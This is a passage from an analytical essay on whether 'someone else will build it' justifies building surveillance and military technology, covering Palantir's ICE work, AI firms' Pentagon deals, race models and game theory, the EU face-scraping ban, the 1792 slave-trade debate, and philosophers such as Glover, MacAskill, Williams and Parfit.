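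| Safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, and use grows by half | 120 | never |

So a firm can be right that its product is safer and that a rival will probably build one if it doesn't, and still do more harm by building than by not building.

### Whether a worse rival is ready

There is good evidence that rivals are often ready to take on work that another firm refuses. Google declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018, and Palantir took over the work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, and xAI had also struck a deal (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*).

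It is harder to say whether the replacement was worse. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. Palantir presents itself as the careful builder, but in the Maven case it was the "someone else" that took on the work. Each firm may sincerely believe it is the responsible one, so its own opinion is poor evidence that it is.

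The argument also requires a rival that could serve the same customer, and no Chinese company will build deportation software for ICE. To defend its ICE work with this argument, Palantir would need to point to another contractor that would do the same job with weaker controls. It did not name one in its letter to EFF.

### Whether the safeguards hold

That letter was part of a dispute about ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people. Palantir says the tool shows the likely addresses of specific individuals, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and denies that its purpose is to find places where ICE could detain many people. EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, and that the tool drew on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. EFF also cites a leaked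 user guide with instructions on how to turn off filters and "display all targets" in a dataset.

EFF campaigns against this work, but sworn testimony and a user guide are better evidence of how agents use a tool than a supplier's description of its purpose. Palantir itself accepts that there is "always the risk of misuse". An independent review could help settle the matter, and New York City's comptroller requested one in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026).

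Permissions and logs restrain individual officers better than they restrain the agency. An officer who looks up his estranged wife breaks the agency's rules, and the log helps to prove it. If the agency itself decides to use medical data to plan sweeps, it can give its agents permission, and the log will record the searches as authorised. EFF points out that authoritarian governments have often kept detailed records of their own abuses.

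A supplier can also change what it is willing to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) reports that Karp used to say he had repeatedly "walked away" from contracts that targeted minorities or that he otherwise found unethical. By late 2025 he was defending the president's immigration policies while Palantir helped enforce them. Thirteen former employees, one of whom had worked with the company's privacy and civil liberties team, condemned Palantir's work for the Trump administration in an open letter they shared with NPR (2025).

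Other firms' promises have not lasted either. Hassabis has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out using its technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Google's 2018 list lasted less than seven years, and in 2026 the company signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI prohibited military uses until 2024. The firms may have had good reasons, but someone who supported a firm because of its limits would have been disappointed.

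Safeguards probably last longer when neither the customer nor the supplier can remove them. OpenAI has tried to keep more control by running its models on cloud servers, with its own security-cleared staff working alongside government users. This makes it harder for the customer to remove the safeguards, but OpenAI could still relax them.

### Whether entry makes the market bigger

Palantir's work for the immigration authorities has grown a great deal. AFSC (2026), a Quaker campaign group, puts Palantir's ICE contracts since 2011 at more than $287 million. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, signed a purchase agreement worth up to $1 billion with the company. In an internal document published by 404 Media, Palantir said it had taken part in a three-week sprint to build a prototype for ICE, and had then expanded its contract because of the results.

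Palantir did not necessarily create the demand behind this growth, since a new administration wanted more deportations and might have bought similar software from someone else. But the sprint suggests that a capable supplier can enlarge the market by showing an agency what it could do. Safeguards can also enlarge the market. A police chief who would not risk buying a tool without audit logs may buy one that has them, and the town then has a system it would otherwise have done without.

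When states compete, one side's building may make the other build faster, but Karp treats the adversaries' plans as fixed. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a similar assumption when he argued that a pause in AI development would only benefit China. Fortune (2023) reported his position alongside his venture firm's investment in a military AI company. If Chinese officials reason as Karp does, American programmes give them a reason to build faster. The comparative claim is strongest if they would have built at the same speed anyway, which neither Karp nor Schmidt can easily show.

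### Whether the firm can leave

Being able to leave makes it less risky to start. Suppose again that the safeguards have a 50% chance of failing and the rival has a 70% chance of stepping in. Holding back leads to 70 units of harm on average, and building and staying leads to 80. But if the firm can leave as soon as the safeguards fail, building leads to an average of only 65, because the harm is 60 if the safeguards hold and 70, the same as for holding back, if they fail.

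This assumes the firm notices the failure. Barak warns that abuse is much harder to detect in classified work, which outsiders can't see. It also assumes the firm is willing to leave, and Karp has made a selling point of staying. In an interview reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he asked whether a "war fighter" would trust a company that "pulls the plug" when something becomes controversial. Soldiers need software that won't disappear in the middle of an operation, but a supplier that promises never to leave gives up its strongest means of enforcing its own limits.

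Leaving may also just pass the work to someone else. In early 2026 the French firm Capgemini responded to criticism by saying it would sell a small American unit that had a contract with ICE. A buyer could carry on with the contract.

A firm's threat to leave is most effective when the customer would struggle to replace the firm, but then it is less plausible that a worse rival is ready to do the work. The firm can rely on both the threat and the argument about a worse rival only if a replacement is available but slow or expensive to bring in. The Pentagon gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services, so replacing an AI supplier takes some effort, though evidently not enough to make the Pentagon give way.

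### Serving a government but refusing some uses

Critics of the comparative claim can accept that democratic governments need good technology, because a firm has more options than building everything or leaving the work to a worse firm. It can supply those governments and still refuse particular uses, as Google said it would in 2018. Microsoft turned down some face recognition deals the same year it promised to supply the US military.

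Karp has objected that companies should not make such decisions, writing in a Washington Post opinion piece that public policy should not come from "unelected engineers running global businesses". Michael Posner, of New York University's business school, answered that companies already decide whom they do business with and are responsible for the harmful consequences. Posner's argument is stronger, because Palantir says it regularly turns down work, and Karp now wants Silicon Valley to set its own limits on domestic uses. A firm that refuses a contract also leaves an elected government free to find another supplier.

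A better reply is that a supplier who refuses loses its influence. Smith told the news network Cheddar in 2018 that Microsoft would be "more persuasive if we're engaged". Microsoft had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration while continuing to sell to it, so a supplier can at least remain a critic. Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon agreement, doubts that engagement achieves much. Hassabis had wanted a say when safety issues came up, but according to Turner the agreement made no binding concessions to employees with ethical concerns. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

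Refusing can also bring influence. Before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it offered terms that included some of the company's proposed language on surveillance and autonomy, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg. Anthropic thought the terms would still let the department set the restrictions aside when it saw fit. Anthropic's refusal also produced much of the publicity around OpenAI's agreement, and Barak hopes this publicity will help raise standards across the industry. He notes that Anthropic's earlier contract with the Pentagon had attracted relatively little attention.

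## The view that the race can be stopped

Brad Smith and Alex Karp both accept the prediction that somebody will build the technology, though they draw different conclusions from it. Other writers doubt the prediction, arguing that it often comes from people who profit when others accept it, that accepting it helps to make it true, and that laws have ended profitable trades before.

### Who says it is inevitable

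Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the word "inevitabilism" for the belief that pervasive data collection is bound to happen. In *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*, published by Smith School of Business, she says such talk "is designed to render us helpless and passive".

Zuboff's main evidence, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), is the history of Google. She recounts that the company at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, it began using them to predict which adverts people would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The same technology allowed both uses. When the public learned in 2009 that Google kept search histories indefinitely, Eric Schmidt said that "search engines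 including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that search engines don't need to keep it, and that Google did so because of how it made money.

DuckDuckGo's search engine is evidence for Zuboff's point. But Google's choice in 2001 made it harder for later firms to choose differently. Zuboff writes that predictions improve with the volume of data, which makes volume a "competitive requirement" for any firm in the business. So she disagrees less than she seems to with people who think competition forces firms to collect data. She thinks it does so only while the business model is legal, and that a democracy can outlaw it.

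In the international version of the argument, the rival is China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would make American firms "fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, which has also backed Flock, funded a website warning that a Californian AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

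People with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, so the facts about China matter too. Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. The article draws on a paper that the journalist co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of the race story, so it is not independent support for his view. Doubts about a Chinese race to AGI do not apply to surveillance, where China already runs some of the world's largest camera and face recognition systems.

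The critics are more convincing when they argue that most of the rivals are in the same country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. If so, one government could impose rules on most of the competitors. The same is true of licence-plate cameras in American towns, because Flock's main competitors are also American.

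In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) grants for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but argues that they gain little by dropping safeguards because a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent protections for a temporary lead. But it also supports the "someone else will" argument, because if rivals can catch up within months, one country's restraint may delay a technology only by months.

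### Responsible powers that arm first

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, criticises the claim that responsible states must acquire dangerous technology before irresponsible ones do. Schwarz's *On the new demise of ethics* describes a panel at a 2024 AI exhibition in Washington. The panellists seemed to suggest that responsible powers need AI weapons to deter others from using them, and would use them responsibly if they had to. The head of a company that makes targeting software said that "the peace activists are actually the pro-war activists, and we're the peace activists!"

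Schwarz calls this incoherent, which goes too far. A state can arm itself in the hope of never having to fight, and this sometimes works. Her better objection is that deterrence assumes everyone involved will behave rationally and the results of their actions will be fairly predictable. AI weapons that act faster than people can deliberate make both assumptions less reliable.

Her essay is about weapons. The argument she attacks is even weaker for domestic surveillance, which does not deter a foreign power. Intelligence gathering abroad is different, because a state that learns of an attack in advance may be able to prevent it.

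### Competition as a kind of natural selection

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has made the best theoretical case for the prediction. In a 2015 paper he defended a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops and changes society in ways that people do not fully control. He restated his theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he was working at Google DeepMind.

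Dafoe accepts that a group can ignore a new technology. But if another group adopts it and becomes richer or militarily stronger, the first group must adopt it too or lose resources to the other. A critic of determinism once wrote that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Over a long enough time, the societies that survive are mostly those that adopted whatever gave an advantage, even if nobody liked the result.

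His main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers brought gun-making under central control and, in his telling, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country had lost the skill. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannons and demanded that Japan open to trade. Over the next fifteen years Tokugawa rule collapsed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

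Japan's restraint had nevertheless lasted about 200 years, so holding back made a large difference to several generations even in an example chosen to show the power of competition. Being an island helped Japan, but Dafoe says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should give countries more room to choose.

Dafoe's mechanism also applies only to technology that gives its users an advantage over those who don't have it. A firm with less data may lose customers to a firm with more. But a town without licence-plate cameras does not lose territory to the next town, and a country that records everyone's movements is not obviously richer or stronger than one that doesn't. People who fear their own police may even become less inventive. Dafoe's theory therefore supports the prediction better for military intelligence than for most of the products that Flock or Clearview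 sells.

To those who say that talk of inevitability robs people of agency, Dafoe replies that reformers with a naive idea of what is possible waste their effort where the system will counteract it, and should direct it where it will have a lasting effect. Zuboff could accept this advice. Competition rewards whatever succeeds under the existing rules, so changing the rules may achieve more than asking firms one at a time to resist.

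### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study why some races are more dangerous than others. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

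The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

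Suppose capability is a random number between 0 and 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. With two teams, it would have won half the time, so the added risk lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by 5 points. This loss is at least as large as the gain, so both teams choose full safety.

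With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk lowers a team's chance of winning without a disaster by only 2 points, and the team gains by cutting safety. But as safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when their safety level reaches 0.4, where a 5-point better chance of winning adds only 2 points to the chance of winning without a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

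The model's formulas give these chances of disaster under other conditions:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity between them makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than precautions, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks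 to catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues say that their model suits races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Surveillance usually has no point at which one company has won. Flock, Axon and Motorola can all sell license plate readers at once, and a firm that arrives late can still win contracts. The model is a closer fit for markets where one firm ends up with most of the customers.

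The model also leaves out the decision that matters most here, whether to build at all. Its teams choose only how carefully to build. A disaster in the model hurts the builders as much as anyone, which gives them a reason to be careful. But a vendor may lose nothing when its camera network harms the people it records, so the temptation to skimp on safeguards could be stronger than in the model.

### When pessimism is enough

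In the opening section's table of payoffs, a firm that built alone got 4, against 3 if both firms held back. Suppose that fines or lost customers cut the lone builder's payoff to 2.5 and leave the others unchanged:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A builds | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is now an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to build if it expects the other to build. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 2.5 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building.

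Usually A can't be sure what B will do. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A gets 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average by holding back, and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by building. Holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds.

| Chance that B holds back | A's average if it holds back | A's average if it builds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 67% | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.25 |

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will hold back, so neither builds. Then an investor persuades both that the product is inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 50%. Customers, costs and fines have not changed, but both firms now build and get 2 each instead of 3. Each sees the other's product on sale and concludes that the investor was right.

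This is why some writers treat talk of a race as a danger in itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assess the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also look for ways of describing AI development that encourage cooperation. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that the framing's accuracy matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

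Direct evidence of this is thin, but Transformer reports one example. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Whether expecting rivals to hold back could stop a race depends on the payoffs. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm builds even if it fully trusts its rival not to. Karp, who would accept limits on military AI if America's adversaries held back, seems to see an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states have reason to share that preference for superintelligent AI, because if such AI would be as decisive as supporters of a race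 believe, racing to build it would bring grave risks of war and loss of control. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because a government may benefit from watching its own people even if every other government does the same.

If the payoffs do fit an assurance game, firms need ways to show that they are holding back, such as audits or public contracts. These would let firms learn whether their rivals are keeping to a limit, which is different from the information that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous, namely how close rival teams are to winning.

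### Europe's ban on scraping faces

A law can make restraint the better choice even for a company that doesn't trust its rival. Suppose every company that builds is fined 1.5, whether or not its rival also builds. The payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both build falls from 2 to 0.5. A now does better by holding back whatever it expects B to do, since it gets 3 rather than 2.5 if B holds back and 1 rather than 0.5 if B builds.

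But the fine deters the firms only if they expect to pay it. If they think they will escape it half the time, it costs them only 0.75 on average. Building alone is then worth 3.25 and building together 1.25, so both firms are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

The European Union's AI Act includes a rule of this kind. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. "Untargeted" means gathering as many faces as possible, as Clearview did, instead of looking for particular people. The ban covers police forces as well as companies, though the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Since August 2025, companies that break the ban have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is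 higher.

Enforcement began slowly. Member states had to name the responsible authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the scraping ban by the end of that year.

Europe's earlier attempts to punish Clearview under data protection law show how hard enforcement can be. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not complied with its order. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the law did not apply to it. The Dutch regulator then said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

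A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign supplier can still punish the supplier's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully. Europe has made Clearview's product much harder to sell there, although the company still exists and still holds pictures of Europeans. That reduces the reward for any firm that builds a similar product.

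*To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which unsafe developers risk a reprimand, and finds that how soon someone can win is crucial. A fine that arrives years after a firm has collected billions of face images may do little to deter it. A review in New Frame, a South African publication, counts Zuboff's reliance on law as a weakness of her work. The unpaid fines lend that criticism some support, but they are a better argument for stronger enforcement than for having no law.

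### The slave-trade debate of 1792

People used the same argument about rivals to defend the Atlantic slave trade. In a 1788 poem, William Cowper mocked an Englishman who pities the slaves but says the French, Dutch and Danes will buy them if Britain doesn't. The slave trade was a far greater wrong than most surveillance, but it is one of the few cases where we can see what happened after a leading country rejected the argument.

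On 2 April 1792 the House of Commons debated William Wilberforce's motion to abolish the British slave trade. Opponents warned that other nations would take over whatever trade Britain gave up. The prime minister, William Pitt, answered that if every nation waited for all the others to agree, the trade would never end. Britain was more deeply involved than any other country, he said, so other countries could cite its conduct as a reason to continue. In the terms of the assurance game, Pitt thought Britain's refusal to stop made other countries less confident that the rest would stop.

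Pitt did not get what he wanted, because the Commons accepted Henry Dundas's proposal to add the word "gradually" and passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85. The Commons later chose 1796 as the end date, but the House of Lords delayed the matter. War with France then made reform harder, and Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807, after Pitt's death.

The opponents' prediction was partly right. Traders from other countries, especially those supplying Brazil and Cuba, carried on, and ships took roughly three million more people from Africa after 1807. But Britain worked to stop its rivals. It signed treaties, paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 in connection with agreements to restrict the trade, and sent naval patrols that freed about 150,000 people. The large-scale trade to Brazil ended only in the early 1850s, after British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian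 waters, and the trade to Cuba ended in the 1860s.

Pitt's side could therefore claim that a leading country's withdrawal had made it possible to put pressure on the rest, though this took about sixty years and the most powerful navy in the world. Denmark had announced its own ban a few weeks before the debate, with effect from 1803, but it had only a small share of the slave trade and could not make others follow. The United States or the European Union might have influence like Britain's over surveillance technology, since many suppliers depend on American or European customers, investors or cloud services. But surveillance technology would be harder to police than slave ships, which a naval patrol could search, because a company can copy a face database to another country without anyone noticing.

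The parallel is much weaker for a single firm. Parliament bound every British slave trader at once, whereas a company that turns down a surveillance contract is more like one Liverpool merchant who leaves the trade while others stay. His leaving might not have changed the number of people taken from Africa, and Pitt's argument about Britain's example would hardly have applied to him.

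## The view that being replaceable does not excuse the builder

Suppose the Liverpool merchant is right that if he leaves the slave trade, another merchant will buy his ships and carry just as many people. Few people today would say this makes it all right for him to stay. But it is hard to explain why it doesn't, especially for someone who judges acts by their effects.

### A weapons scientist and a hundred bandits

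In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who accepts a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. If this excuse works for him, it also works for a contract killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Most of us would not accept it from them. But Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he cannot reject the excuse just because it sounds outrageous and has to find some difference that the scientist's choice makes.

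He starts with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits enter a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead, because nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. Each bandit still eats 100 beans and the villagers still lose their whole lunch, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. If unnoticeable harms count for nothing, none of the bandits did anything wrong the second time.

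Glover avoids this conclusion with his principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If 100 such acts add up to one noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. Each bandit has therefore taken a hundredth of each of the 100 lunches, which adds up to one lunch, the same as the week before. The principle does not cover all-or-nothing results, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

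Surveillance systems often grow in small steps. Suppose 100 engineers each connect one more set of records to a police database, and each set makes every resident very slightly easier to trace. On Glover's principle, each engineer has done a hundredth of the harm, even if no resident would notice if any one engineer's work were removed.

But the principle does not refute the scientist's argument. If one bandit stays at home and a new recruit takes his place, the villagers still lose every bean. The principle applies to acts that add to a harm, and the scientist argues that his act adds nothing.

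Glover doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but the scientist is doing something more specific, taking a job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take. If everyone did that, there would be no more weapons than before. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that once an act's description includes everything relevant, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did.

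Glover looks for side effects of the scientist's refusal. The scientist could spend his time on useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose projects for their usefulness. If he refuses on principle, colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons work, while an applicant who fails to get the job will just complain about the shortage of posts. He can also campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. One engineer's refusal might start a small spiral if it makes the next refusal easier.

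The scientist might instead take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired. Glover is wary of this plan, because someone who deceives his colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life, and may come to despise himself.

Side effects usually count against taking the job, but not always. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, whose refusal may influence nobody, could be right to take the job. He therefore shows only that "someone else will" is rarely a sufficient defence.

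### Ten lives and nine

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) argues for taking replaceability into account. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less good, who would save nine. By taking the job, she therefore saves one extra life a week, not ten. If she instead took a highly paid job and gave away most of her salary, almost all the good her donations did would not have happened otherwise, because whoever would have had that job instead would probably have given little.

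The same arithmetic applies to harm. If an engineer's work would do 10 units of harm and a replacement's would do 9, the engineer adds 1. If the replacement's would do 11, the engineer prevents 1 by taking the job. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why we should subtract what a replacement would have done when we count good but not harm.

MacAskill concludes that it is often ethically better to earn money for charity in a "morally controversial" career than to earn less in an innocuous one. His examples of controversial work include petrochemicals, the arms industry and speculation on wheat. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker. He thinks the moral reasons against these are much stronger, and that a decent person could hardly bring themselves to do the work. In his view, anyone who did would also risk discrediting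 the idea of earning to give.

The exclusion is sensible, but it weakens the argument from replaceability considerably. If a hit man may not take a job even though the gang could replace him, then being replaceable isn't enough to make a job permissible. We first have to ask how bad the work is, and people often disagree about that when the work is surveillance.

MacAskill sets conditions on harm and integrity for controversial careers. The clearest case is when taking the job leaves nobody worse off. Carbon dioxide does a little harm to everyone, whoever emits it. If Sophie works for a petrochemical company and causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off, and her donations benefit the people she gives to. MacAskill says that if everyone affected understood the situation, they would ask her to take the job.

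Surveillance rarely fits this pattern. Two engineers would build systems that make different mistakes, so the police would stop different people. Someone they stop because of one engineer's mistake is worse off than if the other engineer had got the job, even if both systems make the same number of mistakes. MacAskill allows for a change in who suffers if the harm is an unintended side effect and the worker either does less harm than the replacement would or produces a much larger benefit. But an engineer who improves a tool for tracing people cannot easily call the tracing a side effect, since a tool that didn't trace them would be a failure. And an engineer who keeps the salary has no donations to offset the harm.

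The integrity condition is that the job must not betray the worker's deep moral commitments. MacAskill thinks many graduates have no commitment against working in finance, for example, and that others have one because they are mistaken about what would best serve their cause. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. These examples refute the idea that one may never work for a bad organisation. But both men used their jobs to work against what their employers or customers stood for, which is not what most people mean when they say that someone else would do the job.

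A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre suggested that replaceability led MacAskill to give the harms of Wall Street jobs so little weight. 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, has since become more cautious. In its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Replaceability shows that people make less difference than they seem to, but not how much less, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary. Even if it can, its first choice is probably better at the job than the next candidate, so at a firm building a harmful system, the first choice may do more damage than the replacement would have.

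Todd added that under most moral theories in which consequences aren't all that matters, you may not shoot someone just because a hit man is about to do it anyway.

MacAskill himself co-wrote *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, an article 80,000 Hours first published in 2017. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, because people overestimate the good they will do and there is often a harmless job that is nearly as good. A harmful job can also damage their character and reputation, and may violate other people's rights. The article allows exceptions when the benefits are about 100 times the harm, or anywhere from 10 to 1,000 times depending on one's moral views. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. Consent from the people who lose out also matters, and drivers recorded by licence-plate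 cameras usually haven't given it.

### George's job offer

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, tells the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will push the research along faster.

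George has a better excuse than most weapons scientists, because he would probably do less harm than his replacement. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, would tell him to take the job. Williams objects that they would also find this answer obvious. He thinks they overlook something important: each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He connects this with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the convictions he lives by, and utilitarians would have him set it aside whenever someone worse would take his place.

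Williams doesn't think a person must always refuse to take part in something terrible. In his other story, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. In a line MacAskill quotes, Williams supposes that "the utilitarian is probably right in this case", though he denies that the answer is obvious. Jim's case is unusual because the captives beg him to accept. A firm that says its surveillance is better than a rival's could ask the people it will record whether they agree.

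Glover replies that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when others suffer for it. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of it, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover also doubts that strong moral feelings are always reliable. Someone who feels revulsion at animal experiments, then considers their medical value and decides that the first reaction was exaggerated, has not lost their integrity.

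Williams gives George a reason to refuse even if his replacement would be worse. But insofar as the reason is integrity, it depends on what George already believes. A chemist who never minded chemical weapons would betray no conviction by making them. If integrity were the main objection to building a harmful system, it would not apply to engineers who are indifferent to the harm. Williams's point about special responsibility does better, since indifferent engineers are responsible for their own acts too. But it leaves open how bad the alternative has to be before we should do the harmful act ourselves, as Williams thinks Jim probably should.

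### Two killers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each killer can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so if making no difference were an excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He limits the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders are excluded.

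Suppose two vendors each sell face search to the same police force, and either system would be enough to identify everyone in the city. Each vendor can correctly say that removing its system would change nothing. On Parfit's account, they do the harm together, and neither is excused by the fact that the other's system would have been enough.

Parfit later changed his mind about the explanation. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what people do as a group, and can ask instead what each person had reason to believe. If neither killer knew about the other, each expected his own shot to kill, so each acted wrongly and is as guilty as any other murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. Parfit finds it harder to say what is wrong if there was no agreement and each was certain that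 the other would fire. He thinks blame then depends on why they fired. He adds that two murderers "don't deserve only half the blame" that one would.

An engineer who is sure of being replaced is most like the killers who are each certain the other will fire. But both killers do fire, whereas a rival who would have built the system if the first firm had refused may never build anything. Parfit's draft includes a note to add more about "counterfactual intentions", meaning what people would have done in other circumstances, but he never added it there.

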